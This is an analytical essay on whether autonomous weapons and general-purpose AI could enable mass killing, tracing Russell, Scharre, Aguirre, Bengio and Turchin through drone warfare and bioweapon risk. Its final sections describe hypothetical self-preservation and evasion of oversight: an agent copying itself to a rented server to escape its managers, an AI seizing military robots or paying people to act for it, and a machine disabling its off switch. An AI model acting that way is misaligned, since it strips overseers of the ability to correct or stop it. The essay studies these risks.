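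Russell thought both sides of this dispute wrongly assumed that autonomous weapons would be used in the same places as existing weapons, by the same people and against the same enemies. In *Robots in war* he compared this to assuming that armies would fire cruise missiles only where they would once have thrown spears. Even with more accurate weapons, civilian deaths could rise if many more people used them, and for worse purposes.

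Human Rights Watch's appeal to compassion puzzled him because the organization had spent decades documenting atrocities by human beings. Yet he used a version of it himself when he wrote that autonomous weapons are well suited to repression because they are "immune to bribery or pleas for mercy". Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a dictator who replaces them with autonomous weapons doesn't have to worry about that.

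It is unclear when he settled on the argument about mass destruction instead. In the 2023 interview, he recalled writing back to Human Rights Watch that he disagreed with its arguments but supported a ban, because the weapons would become weapons of mass destruction. The essay mentions only the code of conduct when describing his reply, and says he thought about mass destruction while preparing for the Geneva meeting of April 2015. Both accounts could be true if he wrote more than once.

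The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used the same phrase in a slightly different sense. Its August 2015 essay in Scientific American, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, mostly argues that machines could not make the judgements that the laws of war require, that nobody would be accountable for what they did, and that people should not delegate decisions about life and death. The mass destruction it describes would come from battles between autonomous weapons, which might unfold unpredictably and devastate civilians, rather than from someone deliberately launching a million drones at a city.

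Russell also chose this argument because he doubted that appeals to morality and honour would sway governments, especially those that did not trust one another to be moral or honourable. He wanted to show them that autonomous weapons would make their own countries less safe. There was a precedent in the case against biological weapons. In 1966 a group of American biologists and chemists wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that biological weapons, once perfected, would become a cheap and widespread means of mass extermination. Henry Kissinger later argued along similar lines to Johnson's successor, Richard Nixon, that the weapons would spread quickly and that America's enemies would use them on American civilians. Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for other countries to do so. Britain then helped to start the negotiations that led to the Biological Weapons Convention.

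Russell says the United States has accepted this argument before. White House officials, he says, told him the country would never develop or use swarms to massacre civilians. He thought this was naive even if true, because once factories make millions of small weapons, the weapons will not stay with the armies that ordered them. He cited the 75 million Kalashnikovs in private hands.

A political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew a different lesson from 1969 in Issues in Science and Technology's *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a set of replies to Russell's essay. The political scientist argued that the major powers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear weapons, which did the same job better. Even when the Soviet Union broke the treaty with a large secret programme, the other parties were not much less secure. Autonomous weapons, on the other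 hand, will probably do things that no other weapon can, so the major powers will keep them, and so will smaller states that fear their rivals. This objection challenges Russell's hope that knowing the danger would be enough to make states act, but not his account of the danger itself. It is strongest for weapons that win battles and weakest for weapons that are good only for killing civilians, and in 2015 it was still possible to think that very small drones were good only for killing civilians.

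### *Slaughterbots* and Paul Scharre's reply

The confusion with Skynet extended beyond journalists. Russell told Crowder that a very senior Defense Department official had consulted experts and assured him that there was no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world. Russell decided a film would be clearer and wrote a one-page outline, little of which survived in the finished film, *Slaughterbots*.

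The film opens with the chief executive of a fictional arms company on stage, pitching a palm-sized drone that recognises faces. He has it kill a mannequin, then offers a $25 million order that could kill half a city. Politicians and students are later murdered, and nobody knows who is responsible. At the end, Russell appears as himself and explains that the film shows what would happen if someone combined and miniaturised existing technologies. All the drones were computer-generated, but many of his colleagues in AI thought the sales pitch was real. According to Russell, the Russian ambassador in Geneva instead asked angrily why they were discussing science fiction when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Russell estimated that it would take less than two years if a government ran a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

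The best-known critic of the film was Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons and had since moved to a think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he conceded that the film worked well as propaganda but called it "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed. His complaint was about what the film took for granted, and the engineer Robert J. Marks, who agreed with him, reproduced the list in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018):

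- governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre wrote that these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". He argued that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones. He thought "something as simple as chicken wire" could stop the ones in the film. In the film, larger drones blast holes in walls for the others, but Scharre thought that several layers of defence would deal with that. He also doubted that a treaty would help, because terrorists could already turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and because the drones in the film discriminate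 so well between targets that a ban might not cover them. This last objection would be a problem for a campaigner who had argued only from accidental targeting, but not for Russell, who feared the weapons partly because they could discriminate.

Russell and Tegmark replied to Scharre point by point in January 2018, with two colleagues from FLI, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn. They maintained that autonomous weapons could plausibly become scalable weapons of mass destruction. They said the history of arms control contradicted Scharre's claim that a ban would be ineffective or counterproductive, and that it was wishful thinking, at best, to expect an unregulated arms race to make people safer.

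Scharre's reply in February, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), explained the disagreement. People can agree on what a technology makes feasible, he wrote, and still disagree about what will happen, because that depends as much on politics and how institutions react as on engineering. Non-state groups had recently attacked a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones and a Saudi-flagged oil tanker with three remote-controlled boats. Scharre (2018) expected more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, and eventually with drones that cooperate. He did not think these groups were likely to get enough drones, or good enough ones, to justify the phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

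The disagreement is narrower than the articles' titles suggest. Both sides expected terrorists to use more drones and smarter ones. They differed over whether any government would order millions of small anti-personnel weapons and then lose control of them, a question that robotics experts cannot settle.

Terrorists' record with other weapons gives some support to Scharre. In the Future of Life Institute podcast, Kallenborn said that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had resources of perhaps a billion dollars, yet its attempt to make biological weapons was "laughable". Russell replied that the cult had to develop its own biological weapons because no company makes them for sale. Several companies already sell autonomous weapons, so a terrorist group with money would only have to find a seller.

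### Aguirre's arithmetic

Nobody in that exchange had worked out in detail what a massacre by drone would cost. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, tried to in 2020. He first proposed that a weapon of mass destruction is one that lets a single person directly cause many deaths with very little support, such as an army to command. Guns, aircraft and tanks do not qualify, because the deaths they cause rise roughly in proportion to the number of people doing the killing. The definition does not depend on how a weapon kills, so a weapon need not be chemical, biological or nuclear to qualify.

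He then supposed that a small lethal drone might cost $100 if a factory made very large numbers of them. If half of the drones succeeded, each death would take two drones, or $200. He doubled this to allow for delivery:

cost per death = ($100 ÷ 0.5) × 2 = $400

At that rate, 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. Aguirre cited an estimate that a 100-kiloton nuclear strike on the centre of San Francisco would kill about 200,000 people. A nuclear warhead costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, on top of billions for development. He concluded that the drones would be about as cost-effective as nuclear weapons to make and use, and far cheaper to develop.

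All three inputs are assumptions. Aguirre thought $100 was plausible with near-future technology, but it was not the price of anything on sale. The success rate and the doubling for delivery are round numbers, not based on any actual attack. The calculation also assumes that the hundred-thousandth drone succeeds as often as the first, which it probably would not, because people would hide once they knew what was happening.

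Figures from Ukraine suggest how much the estimate depends on its inputs. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, mentions attack drones that cost $500 and reports that 75% of some types never reach their targets. If every drone that arrived killed one person, and Aguirre's allowance for delivery stayed the same, each death would cost $4,000 and 100,000 deaths would cost $400 million. That is ten times Aguirre's total and out of reach for most terrorist groups, though not for most states. But today's drones also need pilots, whose cost neither calculation includes, so one person could not carry out a mass killing with them at any price.

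Aguirre's case was partly about cost, but he also thought that people would be more willing to use autonomous weapons than other weapons of mass destruction, because autonomous weapons are more selective and leave buildings standing. An attacker could spare children and the wounded, and would find it easier to justify killing everyone else. Separately, he worried that autonomous weapons would make war between nuclear powers more likely.

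One sceptical reader replied that, three years after *Slaughterbots*, nobody appeared to be publicly developing such drones, which suggested that they were not so easy to make or not so useful. The cheapest small drones could fly only about 100 metres, and those with a range of kilometres cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. The reader argued that most people in a city are indoors or in vehicles at any time, that an attack would be noisy and people would warn each other by phone, and that the drones would soon run out of power. If such attacks became a real threat, cities could put up light coverings and defensive drones, and people would stay inside more, as they do under bombardment. The reader added that making hundreds of thousands of killing machines is a large industrial project, which a terrorist group could not manage, and that a government would be unlikely to lose that many weapons.

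Aguirre replied that the film was meant to be speculative, like *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about nuclear war, and that the lack of a nuclear war since then does not mean the risk is unreal. He pointed to the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, as evidence that companies were developing autonomous weapons. He thought the reader had assumed that attackers would improve very little and that defenders would be able and willing to protect every place where people gather. Even then, he argued, the defences would be expensive and people would live in fear, so the scenario was hardly reassuring. The reader answered that if attackers improve, defenders will too.

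Aguirre conceded one important point, or at least made clear that he had never disputed it. He thought that smaller states that make or buy the weapons were a much greater risk than terrorists acting alone for attacks that kill more than a thousand people. Arms companies would sell to such states, and some of the weapons would leak from there. Most of what the reader said about terrorists does not refute this version of the argument, but the points about shelter and defence do, because they apply to any attacker.

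### The battlefield record

Many reports from 2025 and 2026 describe the war in Ukraine as the first AI war, or close to it. Some are about huge numbers of drones, and others are about software that guides a drone in its last moments. Very few speculate about one person killing thousands, the capability that Russell's argument depends on.

Russell was right that small flying weapons would become cheap and plentiful, and right about how much this would matter. Choussat attributes 80% of casualties in the Ukraine war to drone strikes, and Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. The blog post *Drones* (2024) estimates that the war has cut the cost of a precision strike by a factor of 10 to 100, so that non-state groups and even individuals can afford one. In the Strait of Hormuz, according to Choussat, the United States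 has been spending millions of dollars to intercept Iranian drones that cost tens of thousands.

But Choussat reports that a human pilot steers most of the small drones that do the killing, by radio or through a long fibre-optic cable. The pilots are therefore more like the million soldiers with Kalashnikovs than like the few people who program a million weapons. In 2017 Russell expected that an attacker who wanted tens of thousands of drones would have to give up human pilots. That may be true of drones launched all at once, but armies at war have scaled up by training many pilots and fighting for years.

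Drones have become autonomous mostly in the last part of the flight, when software steers them to a target the pilot has found. The reason is that the enemy can jam a radio signal, and a drone that guides itself does not need one. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Without GPS and Constant Communication* (2026) that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet replace the operator completely. Under the definition that campaigners and the UN use, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose the target.

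It is sometimes hard to tell whether the human or the AI chose the target. Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, *Found It, Hit It. Already Without an Operator*, quotes someone who is delighted that the AI can detect a target from a kilometre away and mark it with a little square when the human may not see it at all. A pilot who approves whatever is in the square has made a kind of decision, but perhaps not one that meets Article 36's standard of meaningful human control.

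Some claims of full autonomy are older. The Future of Life Institute's *An introduction to the issue of autonomous weapons* (2021) dates the first documented use of an autonomous weapon to March 2021 and of a drone swarm in combat to June 2021. The March date refers to a UN report on Libya, which said that Kargu drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in 2020. Russell accepts this as autonomous killing and notes that the victims were retreating combatants, not civilians whom a machine had mistaken for soldiers. He has also said that the Kargu's manufacturer, which had advertised autonomous attacks, later toned down its claims. Even on FLI's reading, the Libyan case shows autonomous killing but not mass killing.

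None of this reporting describes an attack in which one person or a few people used autonomous weapons to kill thousands. In 2021 Russell knew of demonstrations with up to about 250 drones but of none in which 10,000 fought as a unit, and he said he almost wondered why the technology was not further along. Two years later he said that, as far as he knew, no government had made a Manhattan-style effort to mass-produce the weapons. His estimate of less than two years assumed such an effort, so events have neither confirmed nor refuted it. But the argument depends on someone deciding to build the weapons, and its proponents have to explain why, after nine years, apparently nobody has.

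Choussat's explanation is favourable to Russell. Armies still want pilots because only people can reliably sort out the decoys, camouflage and friendly troops on a battlefield. Someone who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately would not need that skill. Choussat thinks that ethics and the military's other priorities hold such weapons back more than engineering does, and that rogue states, more than the great powers, would want them as a deterrent. If he is right, the errors that worried Human Rights Watch give a decent army reason to wait but would not hinder a murderer. However, his timetable is loose, and he thinks it hardly matters whether cheap swarms become universally available in 5, 10 or 15 years.

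Scharre's side can also cite the war. If three quarters of some types of drone fail to arrive, countermeasures plainly work, even if not well enough. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The Cat and Mouse Game of Preventing Drone Nightmares* expects drones and defences to keep overtaking each other, with neither gaining a lasting advantage. Other experts in the same article are baffled that terrorists have not already carried out a major drone attack. Readers of Choussat's article argued about why when it appeared online as *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. One thought that terrorists prefer simple methods, and another thought that Hezbollah, which gets its drones from Iran, would be glad to have such weapons. Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, agrees with Russell that the weapons could cause mass destruction,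 and accuses armies and the arms industry of playing this down by presenting them as precise and clean.

The biggest change since 2017 is in the motive for building autonomous weapons. The scenario in *Slaughterbots* depended on a company that set out to sell massacres. In Ukraine, each side has an ordinary military reason to remove the pilot, because the other side jams the pilot's signal. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes the resulting move toward full autonomy. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports a warning from the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027. A drone that can finish an attack alone is still a long way from 100,000 drones that obey one person, but armies may acquire most of the parts of a weapon of mass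 destruction without intending to build one.

The same development weakens Russell's appeal to self-interest. Nixon renounced a weapon his armed forces could do without. Russell hoped the major powers would see small anti-personnel drones the same way, as useful mainly to terrorists and tyrants. But these drones now cause most of the casualties in a major war. A general might accept the whole argument about mass destruction and still want autonomous drones, because piloted ones keep getting jammed.

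## The mass-destruction argument applied to general-purpose AI

Bengio's *Militaries will use AI to wage deadlier biological and chemical warfare*, an essay in the November 2023 issue of the Canadian magazine Maclean's, moves from killer drones to rogue AI in three paragraphs. He writes that AI could already fly drones and target particular people by recognising their faces, and he mentions reports of such attacks on civilian areas in Syria and Ukraine. He also worries about chemical weapons, because AI is making it easy to invent new toxic compounds. Biological weapons worry him more, because viruses and bacteria multiply by themselves. These dangers all assume human attackers, but Bengio also fears that developers, in their hurry to build stronger programs, will accidentally create an AI that puts its own survival or proliferation ahead of people. He mentions a threat to the survival of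 humanity only as the extreme case of this last danger.

Attacks with drones or with chemical or biological weapons are cases of misuse, while a rogue AI is a case of loss of control. Russell's argument about scalable weapons of mass destruction was about misuse, so it can extend to a chatbot that helps a terrorist, but it gives no reason to expect an AI to escape human control.

### From munitions to expertise

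The fear about both drone swarms and viruses is that a few people could kill a great many without an army. With drones, though, each further death takes at least one more drone, which somebody has to build, transport and launch. Bengio imagines a publicly available model, trained further on chemical or biological data, that non-experts could use to learn how to make weapons. The model would replace a specialist, much as the software in a drone replaces a soldier, and any number of people could use copies of it at the same time. A biological weapon might also spread from one victim to the next at no cost to the attacker, so there is no equivalent of Aguirre's estimate of $400 per death by drone.

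A person would still decide to attack. The campaigners' demand for meaningful human control would do nothing to prevent it.

Bengio's 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written as a dialogue with a sceptic, includes the objection that humanity has already survived plenty of dangerous technologies. He replies that survival is a low bar, and that the chance of catastrophe depends partly on a technology's power, its autonomy and how many people can use it. Nuclear weapons are extremely powerful, but hardly anyone can get the material and equipment, and states control their use tightly. Anyone can download software or use it over the internet, and since ChatGPT they don't need to know how to program. Bengio sees access to synthetic biology widening in the same way, as companies now make new microbes to order.

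He does not apply the three factors to drones, but they help show how the argument changed. Autonomy was the crucial factor for drones because it removed the need for pilots. A model that teaches people to make biological weapons needs no autonomy, since it only has to answer questions. It is dangerous if its answers are good enough and enough people can use it.

Applying the argument to general-purpose AI removes one of the weakest premises of the drone version, that some government would choose to mass-produce the weapons. Companies build general-purpose AI for ordinary commercial reasons, and ChatGPT alone already had hundreds of millions of users when Bengio wrote the FAQ. But the new version has a weak premise of its own, that would-be killers were held back by a lack of knowledge rather than a lack of skill, equipment or organisation. Anyone who argues that AI makes mass killing easier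 has to show this, because a factory-made drone works when someone switches it on, whereas advice is useful only to people who can follow it.

### Weapons in billions of hands

Russell made the point about accessibility in a November 2026 interview with the Estonian public broadcaster ERR, which Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) summarises in English. He said that within a year, open-weight models could become powerful enough to pose a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people. The developers of an open-weight model publish its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. According to Russell, users could remove the safeguards and use the model to create biological weapons. Nobody can contain the software once it is released, so he suggested that manufacturers build a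 security lock that no one could remove into computer chips.

In 2015 Russell feared that one person would control a million weapons, but now he fears that billions of people will have one each. Such wide ownership alone would make AI more like the Kalashnikov, which he did not consider scalable. The danger he now describes is worse only if each weapon can kill on a large scale, as an epidemic can.

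If so, the number of users matters because a larger group is more likely to include someone who wants to cause mass harm. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in ten million would start an epidemic if they could. A thousand users would almost certainly include no such person, but a billion would include about a hundred. Bengio similarly argues in his FAQ that even if most people are compassionate, a few violent or misguided ones are enough to create the danger. He mentions Chaos-GPT, a joke version of an AI agent that someone had instructed to destroy humanity.

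Bengio's imaginary sceptic points out that restricting access would reduce people's freedom and might leave fewer safe AIs to fight a dangerous one. Bengio agrees that many safe AIs of similar ability would help, and he would restrict only superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe. He worries most that someone will discover a better algorithm and suddenly have a system far ahead of all the others, "something like dynamite in their hands". Keeping that system secret would limit how many people could cause a catastrophe, but it would give the few with access a great deal of power over everyone else.

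### Was knowledge the obstacle?

Reports from 2026 agree that AI makes dangerous knowledge easier to get, but not that knowledge is enough to build a weapon. Lee (2026), in *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, writes that AI could provide detailed knowledge for making biological weapons, but that building one still takes expert skill. GZERO Media's *How AI could make the next global catastrophe easier* (2026), in which the author Annie Jacobsen discusses the growing threat, is more tentative and describes AI as "potentially" lowering the barriers. Bill Gates gave a much more alarming estimate, saying that malicious use of AI to make biological weapons could "cause a billion deaths", according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Issues a Chilling Warning* (2026). Yet he asked for safeguards that would not significantly slow AI development, so someone can take this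 argument very seriously without wanting a pause.

Sceptics often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose failed biological weapons programme also came up in the debate about drones. The cult had money, facilities, members with a scientific education and leaders willing to kill on a large scale. Because it still could not make such weapons work, the sceptics doubt that other terrorist groups could.

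Marshall and Juelich (2026) write in War on the Rocks that they have repeatedly heard this argument from police and security specialists. They accept that biological weapons are very hard to make and that the cult faced real scientific obstacles. But they think the cult may have had biologists but nobody with the specific knowledge the work required. It was also badly organised for the task, and so secretive that it could not make good use of the knowledge it had. They argue that attackers with AI might not repeat these mistakes.

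They are probably right that the cult's failure proves less than the sceptics think, since it is a single case from decades before such models existed. A model could fill gaps in an attacker's knowledge, and someone working alone has no colleagues to keep secrets from. But the model could not supply equipment or practical skill. If those were the main obstacles, a better chatbot would make little difference. Only experiments with people of different skill levels could show how much AI helps.

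### Bengio's formula

Misuse is one of two routes to catastrophe in Bengio's FAQ. He asks his readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change in any relevant way:

- PA is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI, one that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
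- PB is the probability, if A is true, that someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to do something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- PC is the probability, if A is true, that someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- PD is the probability, if A is true and B or C happens, that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

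He combines them like this:

risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. The chance that nobody gives the catastrophic order is 1 − PB, and the chance that nobody sets off a misaligned AI is 1 − PC. Their product is the chance that neither happens, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one does.

The values below are illustrations and not Bengio's own estimates. PA and PD are both 0.5 throughout.

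| Routes to catastrophe | PB | PC | Chance of B or C | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm and loss of control | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Deliberate harm only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Loss of control only | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

A reader who thinks people will never lose control of AI can set PC to zero, and the risk falls only from 0.15 to 0.125. The old argument about weapons therefore still holds for someone who rejects everything Bengio says about rogue AI. Deliberate harm has the larger share because PB is higher than PC in the example, and swapping the two values would reverse the shares. GZERO Media's *AI is changing the doomsday equation* (2026) also gives more weight to people. It argues that AI probably won't end the world by itself, and the bigger risk may be that it helps people trigger a catastrophe they can't control.

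The value of PA is also a guess, though events since 2023 make it easier to take seriously. In November 2026, Russell said in EUalive's *We are building the AI asteroid that may destroy humanity* that AI systems were already "clearly superintelligent" in mathematics. He thought general superintelligence would take a few more breakthroughs, while other people he respects thought it would take none.

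Bengio's formula treats B and C as independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely. They probably aren't, because both begin with someone giving an AI an instruction, and cheap, widespread access makes both more likely. In this example the error would be small. If C happened only when B did, the risk would be 0.125, and if the two never happened together, it would be 0.175.

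The use of a single PD for both deliberate harm and loss of control matters more. Bengio himself writes that societies developed their defences against human beings, and that it is unclear how well these would work against a stronger intelligence. If defences had a 50% chance of stopping deliberate harm but only a 10% chance of stopping a rogue AI, the total risk would rise from 0.15 to about 0.19, and loss of control would account for a much larger share of it.

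PD also covers only the defences that exist now. In the 2018 interview that Slashdot excerpted, Bengio noted that weapons for shooting down drones can use AI too. In the FAQ, he expects safe AI to help detect pathogens and protect computers. Such defences could make the formula's result too pessimistic, but he would not rely on them alone.

He also says that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is true if everyone with access is equally likely to cause a catastrophe and they all act independently. In the example, the chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.4. With a thousandth as many people, it would be 0.4 to the power of 1/1,000, or about 0.9991. The risk would then be about 0.00023, roughly 650 times smaller. In reality the reduction would be smaller, because the people who most want a weapon are also the most likely to steal it. Still,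 no plausible improvement in defences would reduce the risk as much, which explains why Bengio and Russell both worry about models that anyone can download.

### From mass death to extinction

The formula gives the risk of a catastrophe, which for Bengio includes severe damage to human rights and democracy as well as the deaths of a large fraction of humanity. The extinction statement was about a more extreme outcome. The billion deaths that Gates warned of would be an immense disaster but not extinction, since about seven in eight people would survive.

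In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018), Alexey Turchin, who studies risks to human survival, asked what it would take for drones to kill everyone. His deliberately crude first estimate was that one $30 drone for each of about ten billion people would cost $300 billion, even if every drone worked and delivery were free. He assumed a superpower would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon, so each drone could cost no more than $10. He thought mass production could eventually lower the price to about $1.30. Delivery would still be a problem, because a billion drones of 100 grams each weigh 100,000 tonnes and the batteries of small drones last about ten minutes.

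Killing everyone looks much harder under Aguirre's less generous assumptions. At $400 per death, killing eight billion people would cost $3.2 trillion, or 32 times Turchin's limit. Even a superpower could not afford that, although a small state could afford to kill 100,000 people at the same cost per death.

Turchin then turned the usual objections into conditions. Drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only if:

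- a basic drone cost less than $10, and perhaps less than $1;
- drones could travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly aboard larger drones;
- swarms could get through defences and outnumber the protected targets;
- superintelligence arrived at least several years after AI good enough to drive a car became small enough for a drone;
- something turned huge swarms against civilians, such as a world conflict, a cyberattack or a mistaken command.

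Most of these conditions do not hold in 2026. Attack drones in Ukraine still cost far more than $10, and defences stop many of them. Most still need pilots, while general-purpose AI has advanced very quickly, so the technologies may be arriving in the wrong order for Turchin's scenario. The last condition is closer to being met. Tangermann (2026), in *Russia Now Using Fully AI-Controlled Drones to Kill Ukrainian Civilians*, reports that Ukrainian commanders accuse Russia of targeting civilians with fully autonomous drones. This is one side's account of its enemy, but if it is accurate, Russia is already willing to use autonomous weapons in the way Russell feared, though on a far smaller scale than Turchin had in mind.

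Turchin put the chance that drone swarms would cause human extinction at about 1%, without deriving the figure. He thought it much more likely that they would contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. Even if drones killed nine people in ten, he wrote, humanity could survive, with some people perhaps left on remote islands or in submarines.

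Biological weapons avoid two of his conditions. No factory has to produce a dose for every victim, and the people a pathogen infects carry it with them. Turchin thought that such weapons might cost thousands of times less than drones, and Bengio says in his FAQ that even a virus "could destroy humanity", though he doesn't explain how it would reach everyone. But armies have reason to avoid a weapon they cannot control, so Turchin expected biological weapons to appeal more to "existential terrorists", people who want to end humanity. Such people are presumably far rarer than those who want to win a war or terrorise a city.

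Loss of control could lead to extinction without anyone wanting it. Bengio borrows Russell's example of gorillas, which people are driving to extinction as a side effect of pursuing other things, such as profit. A machine much more capable than people might also go on to kill the survivors of a first disaster, whereas an epidemic eventually runs out of people to infect. Unlike Russell's case against drones, this argument assumes that AI systems may pursue goals that conflict with what people want.

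Russell uses different arguments for the two dangers. He warned ERR's audience about biological weapons. In the EUalive interview, published a day after Daily Baltic's summary, he warned that uncontrolled superintelligence could cause extinction. He compared superintelligence to an asteroid that might hit the Earth next Christmas or in five years. He said nobody would use the uncertain date as an excuse to do nothing, and that people are building this asteroid and could stop.

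Autonomous weapons could still make a loss of control more dangerous. Turchin suggested that an AI only moderately more intelligent than people might not have time to invent weapons and would instead take over the robots that armies already had. If the robot army were large enough, he wrote, the program that killed everyone wouldn't have to be intelligent at all and could consist of three instructions: find a human, kill the human, repeat. Bengio told WNYC Studios in an interview that weapons add to the danger of AI systems that act autonomously. In his Maclean's essay, he wrote that the most dangerous scenario he could imagine was an AI that fires missiles by itself.

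A ban on autonomous weapons would give some protection against rogue AI, but probably not much. Bengio points out in his FAQ that an AI that is good with language could pay or manipulate people into acting for it. Criminals might do a well-paid job without learning that an AI had hired them.

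## Human control, from the decision to kill to machines with goals of their own

The word "control" has different meanings in the debates about weapons and extinction. The signers of the weapons letter wanted to ban weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and in that debate control means that a person decides whom to attack. The signers of the pause letter feared "loss of control of our civilization". In the debate about extinction, control means that people can correct or stop a system that pursues goals nobody intended. Russell defines this second problem in *Human Compatible* as retaining "absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us". A quadcopter doesn't raise that problem because it is not more powerful than its owner.

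### Two tests of control

Suppose a militia leader orders a swarm of drones to kill every male between 12 and 60 in a city, a possibility Russell raises in his essay for Issues in Science and Technology. The leader decided on the attack, but software picked each victim, so the swarm fails the campaigners' standard. It meets the other standard, because the drones pursue the goal their owner intended and would stop if he told them to. His ability to stop them doesn't protect the people of the city, because he wants them killed.

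Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to deal with its suppliers. The managers see it cutting costs in ways they never wanted and try to change its instructions, but the agent copies itself to a rented server and carries on. It has no weapon and has attacked nobody, so Article 36's questions about the aim and surroundings of an attack do not apply. But the managers have lost control in the sense that worries Russell and Bengio.

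The campaigners' standard, that a person must approve every target, would make the massacre much harder even with a scalable weapon, because the militia leader would need many willing helpers to approve the targets. It would not stop a murderer willing to approve each killing himself. With the agent, human approval helps only if the person understands what the agent is doing and the agent cannot get around them.

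The two meanings overlap. Article 36 also wanted to know whether a person could still step in after launching a weapon, and a drone that did not respond to an order to return would be out of human control in both senses. But the likely cause with a drone is a broken radio link, whereas the extinction debate is about systems that themselves work against correction.

Even the campaigners' meaning of human control is hard to turn into engineering. Scharre, who had tried to do so at the Pentagon, explained why in the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018). If a missile can search for a tank only for a minute and within a kilometre, the person who fired it still controls what it hits, but a missile that can search for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres is a completely different weapon. Scharre compared the first to a police dog chasing a suspect and the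 second to a mad dog roaming the streets, and he did not know where to draw the line between them.

A designer can restore some control over a weapon by shrinking the area it searches. The nearest equivalent for general-purpose AI is air gapping, or cutting a system off from outside networks. Bengio writes in his FAQ that this might help but would not be enough. Operators still have to communicate with the system, so it could influence them, and companies make money by connecting their systems to as many people as possible.

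### The chess program and the Terminator

Russell compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program to show diplomats that autonomy requires no mind. The weapon chooses its targets from camera images that its operator could not have seen at launch. On this account, the weapon is autonomous because it acts on information that no person has considered, which is also why the campaigners cared about what the operator knows.

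Some governments defined autonomy differently. *Human Compatible* quotes a statement in which the German government counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could learn and develop self-awareness. Russell thought this made as much sense as saying that a missile isn't a missile unless it goes faster than light. Nobody knows how to build a self-aware drone, so a treaty that used the German definition would probably have banned nothing.

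The Terminator pictures that Russell complained about encouraged the same mistake, which FLI also tried to correct. Ariel Conn said in her introduction to the institute's 2018 podcast that malicious AI was the last thing most signers of FLI's pledge against autonomous weapons worried about. "No one thinks the Terminator is in our future", she added. Russell and Bengio had both signed the pledge.

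Five years later, FLI published a letter about nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. This did not contradict Conn, who had denied only that machines would be malicious. Russell wrote in 2019 that the existential risk from AI "does not come primarily from simple-minded killer robots". Still, many listeners must have taken the remark about the Terminator to mean that machines would never turn against people. The campaigners who later warned about general-purpose AI had to explain how a machine without hatred or consciousness could do so.

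### Why a machine might resist correction

Russell's explanation in *Human Compatible* starts from what he calls the standard model of AI. Researchers count a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives, and people supply those objectives. He then argues roughly as follows:

1. People give a machine a fixed objective but leave out something they care about, because nobody can list everything that matters.
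2. The machine looks for the best way to achieve the stated objective, which often pushes whatever they left out to an extreme.
3. A sufficiently intelligent machine can work out that it will fail if someone switches it off too soon. Staying on therefore becomes a subgoal, a step toward the objective. Money, computing power and knowledge become subgoals too, because they help with almost anything.
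4. When people notice their mistake and try to intervene, the machine has a reason to stop them.
5. If the machine is better than people at predicting and planning, it will probably succeed.

Russell's example is a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee. In an illustration with made-up numbers, the machine scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it does not. If it leaves its off switch alone, there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, so its expected score is 0.95. If it disables the switch first, the errand fails only 1% of the time, so its expected score is 0.99. The machine therefore disables the switch. It does not fear death or resent the person who wanted to stop it, but that person's wishes do not count toward its score.

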